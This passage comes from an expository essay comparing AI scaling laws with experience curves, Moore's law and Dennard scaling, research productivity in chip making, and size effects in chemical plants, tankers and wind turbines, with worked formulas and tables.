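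William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who proposed the last formula in the table, objected that the data include only technologies that survived. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* quotes him as saying, "History is written only about the victors." A technology that never found a market leaves no long record of production and cost. The laws may therefore look more reliable in these data than they would to an investor choosing among ten young technologies, most of which will fail.

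This objection seems right, and it applies to later samples too. Lafond and colleagues took their 51 technologies from an earlier set chosen for having improved significantly, and they acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased. The bias weakens the comparison between formulas less, because all of them were tested on the same surviving technologies. It matters most for predicting whether a new product will have an experience curve at all.

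### How far ahead a cost forecast can reach

Later research asked how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

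K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly, and it grows faster because a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up every year.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate K at 0.153 in natural logarithms. A ten-year forecast based on 40 yearly changes is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. A forecast based on only five is typically off by a factor of about 2.3, and two thirds of its expected squared error comes from uncertainty about the drift.

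Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies. After they allowed for each one's volatility, the forecast errors closely followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate in advance how much to trust a prediction. Lafond and colleagues then extended the method to Wright's law. They found that it did only slightly better than a simple trend over time, even though their test gave it a considerable advantage by using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

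### Why Wright's law can look like an exponential in time

Devendra Sahal, a political scientist, had explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A·e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

y = B·(A·e^(gt))^(−w) = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

The cost now falls exponentially over time at a rate of wg, although Wright's law itself has no term for time.

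For example, a learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent of 0.322. If production grows by 30% a year for long enough, cumulative production also grows by 30% a year. The cost then falls by about 8% a year (1.3^(−0.322) ≈ 0.919) and halves roughly every eight years.

The algebra also works backwards. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then a graph of cost against cumulative production will show a power law with exponent w = m/g, even if experience contributed nothing to the fall in cost. Using figures from Lafond and colleagues, we can compare the learning rate fitted directly with the one that Sahal's formula implies.

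| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate, fitted | Learning rate, from m/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% | 45% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% | 7% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% | 86% |

The milk figures, which track performance instead of cost, show that a learning rate can mislead. Milk improved by only about 2% a year, yet its learning rate implies that dairy farmers learn almost four times as fast from experience as solar manufacturers. The rate is so high because it measures improvement per doubling of cumulative production, and milk's cumulative production grew so slowly that a doubling would take about a century. Lafond and colleagues attribute such large exponents partly to the way they estimated production before their records began.

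Production tends to grow exponentially in these data, and adding it up over the years smooths out most of the irregularities. The records therefore make it hard to tell whether making more units causes the cost to fall. Falling costs could easily cause the growth in production instead, since a lower price brings more buyers. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This counts against Wright's law, though patents are an indirect measure of experience.

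The answer matters for policy, because a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on something like Wright's law being causal. Nagy and colleagues consider what would happen if solar production suddenly grew faster. Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster, while an exponential trend over time predicts no change. In the earlier example, raising production growth from 30% to 60% a year would eventually raise the yearly fall in cost from 8% to about 14%, if Wright's law is causal. The database contained too few technologies with changing growth rates to test which prediction is right.

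### Deriving the power law from a search for better designs

Sahal's algebra does not explain why a cost should follow a power law of production. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues derive such a law from a simple model of trial and error, building on earlier models of the same kind.

In the simplest case, a product has a single component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. At each step, engineers try a new version with a random cost in that range and keep it only if it is cheaper. If the current cost is c, the chance that the next version is cheaper is also c, and a successful version halves the cost on average. The average change per attempt is therefore

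dc/dt = −c·(c/2) = −c²/2

so after many attempts the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Each success cuts the cost by about the same proportion, but successes become rarer. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. The combination produces a power law.

Real components affect one another. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, it may have to change the neighbouring steps too. In the full model, changing one component also changes the cost of d − 1 others, and engineers accept the change only if the total cost of the whole group falls. Finding a cheaper combination of d random costs is much harder than finding one cheaper part. The exponent becomes

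w = 1/(γd)

where γ describes how rare cheap versions of a single component are. The more connected the design, the more slowly its cost falls. When γd equals 3, the exponent is one third, which gives the Eighty Per Cent Curve.

Components usually differ in how many others they are connected to. A component that is hard to change without disturbing many others can become a bottleneck. As the rest of the product gets cheaper, this component comes to account for most of the cost, and the total cost then barely falls for long periods, with occasional large drops. The cost falls more steadily when the connections are spread more evenly.

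McNerney and colleagues obtained the power law without assuming one, and their simulations matched the formula. However, the value of 3 reproduces a common learning rate and does not come from measurements in an aircraft factory. The model counts attempts at improvement, so it yields Wright's law only if engineers make attempts in proportion to the number of units they produce. It also sets no minimum cost, although every real product needs some materials and labour.

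This model resembles the geometric theory of AI scaling, in which the exponent shrinks as the data vary in more independent ways. In both, a search becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. But every improvement in this model is a change to the design or the production process, whereas the AI experiments hold the method nearly constant.

### Two kinds of curve

The shared mathematics makes it easy to treat an experience curve as evidence about scaling. The quantities involved are quite different.

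| | AI scaling law | Experience curve |
|---|---|---|
| Output measured | Prediction error of one model | Cost of one unit |
| Input | Compute, parameters and data used for that model | All the units made so far |
| What drives the curve | More resources in a single system | Learning, research, larger factories and cheaper materials |
| Design | Nearly fixed | Fixed for Wright's airframes, repeatedly changed for solar modules |
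| Latest unit compared with the first | More capable | Cheaper, and sometimes more capable |

For this reason, it would be a mistake to compare the exponents directly. The airframe exponent of about 0.32 measures how quickly the cost of each airframe falls as production grows. The language model exponent of 0.05 measures how quickly the model's total loss, or prediction error, falls as spending grows. The larger exponent for airframes therefore does not show that aircraft scaled better than AI.

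Measuring performance instead of cost does not remove the problem if performance is plotted against time. Basnet and Magee report that the performance of many technologies usually improves exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. These are gains in capability, but they come from a series of improved designs.

Whether a lower cost leads to greater capability depends on the product. A buyer who can afford twice as many solar panels gets twice as much electricity, because power from separate panels adds up. Two identical aircraft can carry twice as many passengers as one, but they can't fly any further. A second copy of a language model can serve more customers, but it has the same loss as the first. To gain capability from cheaper compute, a developer has to put more of it into one model, and a scaling law describes how much this lowers the loss.

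### What a falling price adds to a scaling law

Suppose that a system's capability Q rises by k points each time its compute C doubles, so that Q = a + k·log₂(C), where a is a constant. Suppose also that the price of compute starts at p₀ and halves every T years. A developer with a fixed budget S can then buy

C = (S/p₀)·2^(t/T)

after t years. Substituting this into the first formula gives

Q = a + k·log₂(S/p₀) + k·t/T

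Capability rises in a straight line, by k points every T years, with no increase in spending, because exponentially cheaper inputs exactly offset the diminishing returns. The next table shows the case where each doubling of compute adds 3 points and its price halves every two years. The last column uses the exponent of 0.18 for the part of a language model's loss that training can still remove.

| Years | Compute for the same money | Capability gained, logarithmic returns | Removable loss, starting from 100 |
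|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 78 |
| 10 | 32 | 15 | 54 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 30 | 29 |

Doubling the budget would immediately add 3 points, as much as waiting two years would. In the power-law column, constant spending removes about 12% of the remaining loss every two years, so the absolute gains shrink.

These calculations assume that the price keeps halving. Under Wright's law, it halves at regular intervals only if cumulative production keeps growing exponentially. One developer can hold its budget constant and still benefit while the rest of the market expands. But if all buyers together spent a constant amount each year, then with a 20% learning rate the price would eventually fall in proportion to t^(−0.47), where t is time. Each further halving would take about 4.3 times as long as the last, and capability with logarithmic returns would rise more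 and more slowly.

### Both curves in AI

AI has both a scaling law and rapidly falling prices. Sam Altman's figure of a tenfold fall every 12 months means the cost of using a given level of AI halves about every 3.6 months. *The Price of Progress* reports a threefold yearly gain from better methods, which is equivalent to halving the cost every 7.6 months. The price of solar modules halved about every six years.

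The AI figures measure different things. Altman was describing what customers pay, which can fall because of cheaper chips, better methods, smaller models or lower profit margins. Anson Ho's best guess for the gain from better methods is also tenfold a year, but the match may be a coincidence, since his estimate leaves out chip prices and profit margins.

In the logarithmic relation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. If better methods make a fixed training budget equivalent to ten times as much compute each year, capability rises by about 0.39 units a year. At the threefold rate, it rises by about 0.18 units. Cheaper chips would add to both figures. This is only a rough illustration, because the evidence for the relation is weak.

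Developers have increased their spending, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add another 0.27 units a year on the same scale. Much of the recent progress in AI has therefore come from larger budgets, beyond what falling prices alone would have produced.

The price of a token is also an unreliable guide to the price of a completed task. Nagy and colleagues note a similar problem with transistors, since one in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early transistor sold separately. Tokens also vary, and models that write out intermediate steps use many more of them. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens to solve a problem, the customer pays twice as much for the answer. The answer may be better, in which case the customer has gained capability by buying more computing, or the older model might have given the same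 answer for half the price.

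## Microchips: Moore's law and the rules for shrinking transistors

Moore's law, the historical trend most often compared with AI scaling laws, describes how the number of components on a chip grew over time. The chip industry also had a scaling law in the stricter sense, a set of rules that IBM engineers published in 1974. The rules linked a transistor's size to its speed and power consumption, and guided chip design for about 30 years.

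### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mostly transistors, which act as electrical switches. Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible.

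Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point manufacturers throw away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore noted that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, which would bring it to about 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five data points.

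The forecast was about right. Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had doubled about every year, but he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The familiar two-year version of Moore's law comes from this second paper.

In both papers, the horizontal axis shows the year. Moore's law has no term for silicon, money or research, so we can't use it to work out how much better a chip would be if its maker put twice as much of something into it. (Where production also grows exponentially, the record of chip costs fits Wright's law about equally well.)

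In 1975, Moore tried to explain the trend by dividing the growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 into three factors. The last column of the table gives each factor's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Increase in components per chip | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20× | 27% |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32× | 31% |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100× | 42% |
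| All three | about 65,000× | 100% |

Only the larger chips resemble an added resource, since they use more silicon. They also depended on better manufacturing, because a large chip is practical only if defects are rare. The biggest factor was what Moore called cleverness. Early chips wasted much of their area on wiring and gaps between components, and designers gradually filled that space. Moore thought further cleverness could give at most another fourfold gain. The other two factors had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he forecast.

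### Dennard's rules for smaller transistors

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how shrinking a transistor changes its performance. A MOSFET is the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips. Current flows between two of its terminals through a short channel of silicon, and a third terminal, the gate, turns this current on or off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. The transistor turns on when the gate's voltage passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage.

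If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate begins to lose control of the current. The solution was to shrink all the transistor's dimensions together. If engineers divide every length by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, they must also divide the voltages by k and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so electrons move as fast as before but have a shorter distance to cover.

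Each new generation of chips typically used a k of about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation fit about twice as many transistors in a given area.

| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | One generation (k = 1.4) | Five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths, voltage and current | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.19 |
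| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 | 29 |
| Switching speed | k | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.0064 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result in the last row was the most valuable to the industry. A chip's power consumption is proportional to the number of transistors, their capacitance (the charge needed to raise their voltage by a given amount), the clock speed and the square of the voltage. For a fixed area, these change by factors of k², 1/k, k and 1/k², which multiply to 1. A chip with twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, therefore gives off no more heat than the old one. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without this property, because the added transistors would eventually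 have melted the chip.

Dennard and colleagues checked the rules by building transistors at two sizes, with k equal to 5. The insulator was 100 nanometres thick in the larger device and 20 in the smaller, whose channel was about one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) long. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller device, its measured curves closely matched those of the larger one. They suspected that the exact match in current was partly luck, since other measurements showed electrons moving about 10% less easily in the smaller device.

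These rules meet most of the conditions for a scaling law. They describe what one chip can do, they apply to the same transistor design at different sizes, and engineers could use them to predict a device's performance before building it. Performance also rises steeply as transistors shrink. With k² times as many transistors switching k times as fast, a chip can do k³ times as many operations per second, or about 2.7 times as many per generation, with no increase in area or power.

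But k measures how small the transistors are, and a smaller transistor takes less material and energy. To make one, a manufacturer first needed a way to draw finer patterns on silicon, and putting more of anything into the existing design wouldn't achieve that. Dennard's rules described only what would follow once the manufacturer could draw those patterns.

### Why the rules stopped working

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. The leakage depends on the threshold voltage relative to the thermal voltage, which is set only by temperature and so doesn't shrink with the transistor. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour did not scale. They considered cooling the chips but found that the current would then no longer follow its scaling rule.

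The exception mattered little while thresholds were high. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, gives figures from which we can estimate that lowering the threshold by 0.16 volts increases leakage about a hundredfold. If the threshold starts at 0.4 volts, one generation of Dennard scaling lowers it to 0.29 volts and multiplies each transistor's leakage by about 27. The next generation lowers it to 0.20 volts and multiplies the leakage by a further factor of about 10.

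Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. They couldn't keep lowering the supply voltage either, because a transistor switches slowly when the supply is only a little above the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues report that the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards.

If the voltage stays constant while everything else follows the rules, power per unit area rises by a factor of k², so it doubles with each generation. Holding the clock speed constant as well reduces the increase to a factor of k, or 40% per generation, which is still unsustainable.

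By then, chips also couldn't produce much more heat without overheating, because the industry had never followed the rules strictly. It kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the 2-micrometre to the 0.5-micrometre generation. The extra power was tolerable because chip makers had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power unless it is changing state. When voltages did begin to fall, designers used better circuits to double the clock speed in each generation, although Dennard's rules allowed for only a 40% increase. Power per unit area rose about 30-fold. The National Research Council puts the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, and the fastest processors were approaching it.

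The speed of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, a total of over 650-fold, before growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s. The magazine Asterisk reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. The saving depends on the software being able to divide its work between the cores. Manufacturers also designed more specialised processors, which avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose ones.

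Transistors kept shrinking too, but with new materials and shapes. In *MOS Scaling*, Thompson, Packan and Bohr calculated that the traditional insulator would become so thin that electrons would leak through it. In 2007 the industry switched to an insulator based on hafnium. Rambus, a chip company, quotes Mark Bohr of Intel as saying that Dennard's simple rules are "now no longer a sufficient strategy". His list of replacements includes metal gates, transistors with more than one gate, and strained silicon, which engineers stretch or compress so that electrons move through it more easily.

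Dennard and his colleagues derived their rules from the physics of the transistor, so they could identify the term that didn't scale about 30 years before it became a serious problem. The AI scaling laws have no agreed derivation in which researchers could look for such a term.

### Research, factories and new processes

The number of transistors per chip kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. If this came from adding resources, research is the most obvious candidate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

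Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing the total research spending of more than 30 chip and equipment companies by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. The estimated fall in productivity depends on which companies and spending are counted, but it was at least eightfold on every measure they tried.

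Whether this is a poor return depends on how progress is measured. Each researcher now achieves a much smaller fraction of a doubling than before, but every doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier doublings combined. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, while annual research effort grew 18-fold. Plotting transistors against effort on logarithmic axes would give a slope of about 5, much larger than the AI exponents. As with Wright's law, though, two exponential trends would produce a straight line on these axes even if neither affected the other, so the slope is weak evidence of what an additional researcher contributes.

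Research also differs from training compute as an input, because chip researchers work to change the production method. Their results then apply to every chip the company makes.

Chip factories have also become much more expensive. An informal industry rule, Rock's law, holds that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, and a leading factory now costs well over $10 billion. For decades, transistors still became cheaper. If the cost of a factory doubles in four years while the number of transistors per chip quadruples, the factory cost per transistor halves, as long as the factory produces the same number of chips.

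That no longer seems to be enough. Asterisk reproduces industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and later rose. The number of transistors on the best chips has kept growing. But if these estimates are right, the number per chip that gives the lowest cost per transistor, which is what Moore plotted in 1965, has stagnated for more than a decade.

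The money also bought different equipment in each generation. Makers form the pattern on a chip by projecting ultraviolet light through a mask, and the wavelength of the light limits how small the details can be. They have had to keep developing light sources with shorter wavelengths, along with purer materials and better ways of depositing and etching thin layers. Constantin, in *The Enchippening*, attributes the shrinking of transistors to many independent innovations in many fields.

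The transistor's basic design changed little for a long time. Thompson and colleagues credit conventional scaling with shrinking the gate from 10 micrometres in the 1970s to 0.1 micrometres. But the manufacturing process changed in every generation, and those changes account for most of the improvement. A company that had spent 18 times as much on its 1971 process would have made more chips without making them much better.

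### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law became a plan as well as a forecast. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the next doubling of density as their goal. Companies had good reason to coordinate, because a new generation of chips needs light sources, chemicals, design software and test equipment from many different suppliers, and a delay by any one of them delays the whole generation. From the 1990s the industry therefore published joint roadmaps with the expected dimensions of chips for years ahead. A supplier could invest in a machine for the next generation because it expected everyone else to be ready at the same time. A chip maker that missed the date risked losing customers to one that met it.

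In this sense Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. Some of its regularity probably came from companies adjusting their research budgets to stay on schedule, which would explain how the growth rate stayed constant while research effort rose 18-fold. But a shared target could not overcome physical limits. The industry wanted lower voltages and faster clocks as much as it wanted smaller transistors, yet progress on voltage and clock speed stalled.

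Unlike Moore's law, the relation between compute and loss in AI models comes from experiments that one team can run in a few months, and a model's loss doesn't depend on what investors expect. Testing Moore's law would require the whole industry to ignore the schedule and observe the result.

The growth of compute over time is more like the chip industry's roadmap. Developers build larger models because they expect the scaling law to hold, and their spending encourages chip makers and power companies to expand, which makes the next increase possible. If developers lost confidence, compute and the capability of the best models would grow more slowly, even if the scaling law remained accurate.

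Expectations may also affect the curve slightly. If a large model does worse than predicted, its team will probably look for a mistake and fix it, but they have no reason to look if the model matches the prediction. Published results could therefore appear more regular than they would without those fixes.

### Lu's argument about efficiency doublings

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) connects AI scaling with the kind of progress that Moore's law describes. Lu treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract quantity called logical compute. It counts the work that training a model would take in a standard form, with every calculation done at the same precision. A real chip that skips unnecessary multiplications or uses less precise numbers does the same logical compute with less energy, as long as the loss stays the same.

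The energy needed for training is then

energy = logical compute / efficiency

where efficiency covers chips, software and the design of the model. Lu thinks this explains why the scaling laws have survived so many changes in hardware and technique. The changes affected the efficiency and left the relation between logical compute and loss alone. It also means that diminishing returns show up as a rising bill for energy and equipment, which developers can hold down only by doubling their efficiency again and again.

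He puts this into a formula. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of power every year and its efficiency doubles r times a year. The removable part of the loss, as a fraction of its starting value, is after t years

X = (1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r·ln 2))^(−b)

where b is the scaling exponent. Lu's chart uses an exponent of 0.063 and takes one doubling every two years as the pace of Moore's law. The table adds the exponent of about 0.18 from the Chinchilla refit.

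| Growth in efficiency | Removable loss after 10 years, exponent 0.063 | Removable loss after 10 years, exponent 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 65 |
| Doubling every two years | 75 | 44 |
| Doubling every year | 63 | 27 |

(The removable loss starts at 100.)

Lu does not explain why he chose an exponent of 0.063, and it looks too low. His formula covers only the removable loss, for which the Chinchilla constants give an exponent of 0.15 in the original fit and 0.18 in the refit. With an exponent of 0.18, ten years at the pace of Moore's law removes more than half of that loss instead of a quarter.

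The formula also adds up the compute from every year, as if the developer spent the whole decade training one model, so the loss falls even when efficiency doesn't improve. Developers usually train a new model within months, using only the compute available in that time. With constant power and no gain in efficiency, each new model would then be no better than the last. Efficiency therefore matters more than it does in Lu's calculation.

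A more serious difficulty is that Lu fits no new data. If a new method gives a lower loss than the curve predicts, one can always attribute the difference to efficiency, so no new method could contradict the law unless researchers measured efficiency separately. Lu proposes a suitable unit, logical operations per joule, but reports no measurements. Some changes, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, also don't fit the scheme easily, because they seem to have made the curve itself steeper.

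Still, the comparison with Moore's law is useful, because both AI and chips have needed a constant supply of new methods to keep up their pace of improvement. Without new methods, an AI developer can still get a somewhat better model by using more compute, at a steeply rising price, while a chip maker that repeats last year's process only gets more of the same chip.

So far, developers have mostly managed to supply the extra computing power. According to Asterisk, the speed of graphics processors, the chips that most developers use for training, doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so the other factor of about 3.5 must have come mainly from using more chips and running them for longer. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a fifth of the growth. But a 3.5-fold yearly increase becomes more than 500-fold in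 five years, and no company can expand its computing centres at that rate for long. Once that expansion slows, further progress will depend much more on the efficiency gains that Lu describes.

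## Ships, chemical plants, wind turbines and rockets: what size and fuel buy

Engineers improved ships, chemical plants and wind turbines largely by making them bigger, whereas chip makers improved transistors by making them smaller. Engineers can also make a rocket faster by giving it more fuel for each tonne of payload. In one respect these machines are more like AI models than chips are, because builders can improve them by buying more of a resource, such as steel or fuel. Their scaling laws come mostly from geometry and physics, so we can see why they hold and where they should stop holding.

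### Surfaces, volumes and weight

Under the square-cube law, doubling every length of an object multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight. Whether this favours large machines depends on what the surface and the volume each do.

A larger storage tank needs less steel for each litre it holds, because its volume grows faster than its surface area. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, the economist Richard Lipsey (2017) uses the example of a closed cube with sides of length s. It holds s³, takes 6s² of plate and has 12s of welded seams, so each unit of capacity needs 6/s of plate and 12/s² of welding. Doubling the length of the sides halves the plate needed per litre and cuts the welding to a quarter.

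Engines can benefit too, since they produce power throughout their volume and lose heat through their surface. Basnet and Magee write the power per unit of volume as

A − B/s

where s is the engine's size, A is the power produced per unit of volume and B/s is the part lost as heat. The Chinchilla formula for language models has a similar shape, with a limit and a gap that shrinks as a power of the input. Here, halving the gap takes an engine twice as long, with eight times the volume. Lipsey gives this effect as one reason why steam-powered factories were much larger than the water-powered ones they replaced. Electric motors have almost no such advantage beyond a very small size, so factories could later put a separate motor on each machine.

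Size is a disadvantage for structures. Weight grows with the cube of length, but the strength of a column grows only with its cross-sectional area, which grows with the square of length. If the proportions and material stay the same, the stress from a structure's own weight therefore grows in proportion to its length. Any fixed design has a maximum size, beyond which engineers need thicker parts, stronger materials or a different shape.

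### The six-tenths rule for chemical plants

A chemical plant consists largely of containers, such as tanks, reactors and pipes. If the cost of a container follows its surface area and its capacity follows its volume, cost grows as capacity to the power 2/3. Doubling the capacity then multiplies the cost by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Engineers often use an exponent of 0.6 instead, which gives 1.52, and call this the six-tenths rule. The general formula is

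C₂/C₁ = (Q₂/Q₁)^E

where C is the cost of each plant, Q is its capacity and E is the exponent. Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* (2000) puts E at 0.6 to 0.75 in most cases.

| Capacity multiplied by | Total cost, E = 0.6 | Cost per unit of capacity, E = 0.6 | Cost per unit of capacity, E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
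| 100 | 15.8 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

In *Why Big Always Wins*, Mark Jones, who worked for the Dow Chemical Company, demonstrates the geometry with folded paper cups. He folded one cup from a square of paper 8.5 inches wide and another from a square half as wide. The small cup used a quarter of the paper but held only an eighth as much. Eight small cups would therefore hold as much as the large one but take twice the paper and eight times the folding.

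Economists have studied the rule since at least the 1950s. Frederick Moore (not Gordon Moore of Moore's law) looked at evidence from metal processing, chemicals and mining in *Economies of Scale* (1959). Lipsey cites a sample of 288 types of equipment with an average exponent of 0.656, close to 2/3. At that exponent, doubling the capacity adds about 58% to the cost. But the average is a poor guide to any particular machine, because the standard deviation was 0.27. Exponents within one standard deviation of the average correspond to cost increases of about 30% to 90%.

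The exponent for a whole plant depends on what it contains. Seoul National University's lecture *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives a range of 0.5 to 0.85, with an average of 0.6 and an accuracy of only 25% to 50%. For plants with many gas compressors, it gives 0.8 to 0.9. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends estimating how the cost of each major component scales and then blending the exponents, which it does with a cost-weighted average.

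But a blended exponent can't stay constant. Suppose half of a plant's cost is vessels with an exponent of 0.6 and half is machinery with an exponent of 0.9. The plant's exponent is then 0.75. At 100 times the capacity, machinery accounts for 80% of the cost and the plant's exponent has risen to 0.84. An engineer who fitted a power law to small plants would therefore underestimate the cost of a very large one, even if every component followed its own power law exactly.

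The geometry also assumes that the walls stay about equally thick. Lipsey points out that if they had to thicken in proportion to the container's size, the material would grow as fast as the capacity and the saving would disappear. He thinks this is uncommon, but it happens in pressurized containers. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, so a cylinder twice as wide needs a wall twice as thick to hold the same pressure. Jones's claim that bigger is always better for capital efficiency is therefore too strong, though he accepts that a limited market or supply of raw materials can restrict a plant's size. A dairy or biofuel plant, for example, must collect materials from further away as it grows, and transport costs rise quickly.

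Larger plants can also be harder to build and run. *Who Learns What?* (Cantley and Sahal, 1980) reports that fossil-fuel power units of 60 to 89 megawatts were available 91.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for units of 600 megawatts or more. If a unit ten times as large followed the six-tenths rule, it would cost 60% less per megawatt, but the lower availability would reduce the saving to about 50%. Larger units also took longer to build. A line fitted to the data gives 33 months for a 200-megawatt unit and 54 months for a 600-megawatt unit.

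Under the six-tenths rule, capacity grows as cost to the power 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so doubling the budget for a single plant buys about 3.2 times the capacity. That is a far better return than under any AI scaling law, but the extra capacity only makes more of the same product, and two small plants could make the same quantity at a higher cost. Like Wright's law, the rule is mainly about cost, but it concerns the size of a single plant.

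Jones uses trucks to compare the effects of size and production experience. A large mining truck carries 350 cubic yards, roughly 127 times as much as a pickup, which carries about 2.75. North American factories built over six million light trucks in 2012, so light trucks should have had an enormous advantage from experience. Mine operators still buy the large truck because it moves material more cheaply.

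### Tankers

An oil tanker is a moving container, so the same reasoning applies to its hull. Its cargo capacity grows with the cube of its length, while the area of its plating grows with the square. At a given speed, friction with the water also grows roughly with the area of the hull. A tanker twice as long can therefore carry eight times as much oil with about four times the steel, or somewhat more if it needs thicker plates, and about four times the fuel. It also needs few additional crew.

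Lipsey gives an even more favourable estimate, in which the cost of a ship grows only in proportion to its length. Doubling its capacity would then add 26% to the cost. This seems too low for a tanker, since the area of the plating alone grows faster than the length.

Making a ship bigger can also raise its top speed, which adding a second small ship wouldn't do. The maximum speed of an ordinary hull grows with the square root of its length at the waterline, so a ship twice as long can go 41% faster. In terms of the ship's volume, the exponent is only 1/6, similar to the 0.18 that relates compute to the removable part of a language model's loss, though the outputs are too different for the match to mean much. Tanker owners mostly forgo the extra speed to save fuel. By the usual formula, a 330-metre tanker could reach more than 40 knots, but such ships normally sail at about 15.

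Tankers stopped growing well before they reached a structural limit. The largest ever built, the *Seawise Giant*, could carry about 565,000 tonnes, while very large crude carriers today usually carry around 300,000. The biggest ships sat too deep in the water for many ports and canals, and few customers needed so much oil in one delivery.

### Wind turbines: more power, but even more material

Geometry favors large size less in wind turbines. A turbine takes energy from the air that passes through the circle swept by its blades, so at a given wind speed its power grows with the square of the rotor's diameter. If designers enlarge every part in proportion, the turbine's mass grows with the cube of the diameter. Doubling the diameter then gives four times the power but takes eight times the material, or twice as much per kilowatt.

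The power of wind turbines has closely followed the square of their rotor diameter. The Vestas V15 of the early 1980s had a 15-metre rotor and produced up to 55 kilowatts. The company's V236, a recent offshore model, has a 236-metre rotor and produces up to 15,000 kilowatts. The diameter grew by a factor of 15.7 and the power by a factor of 273, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.04.

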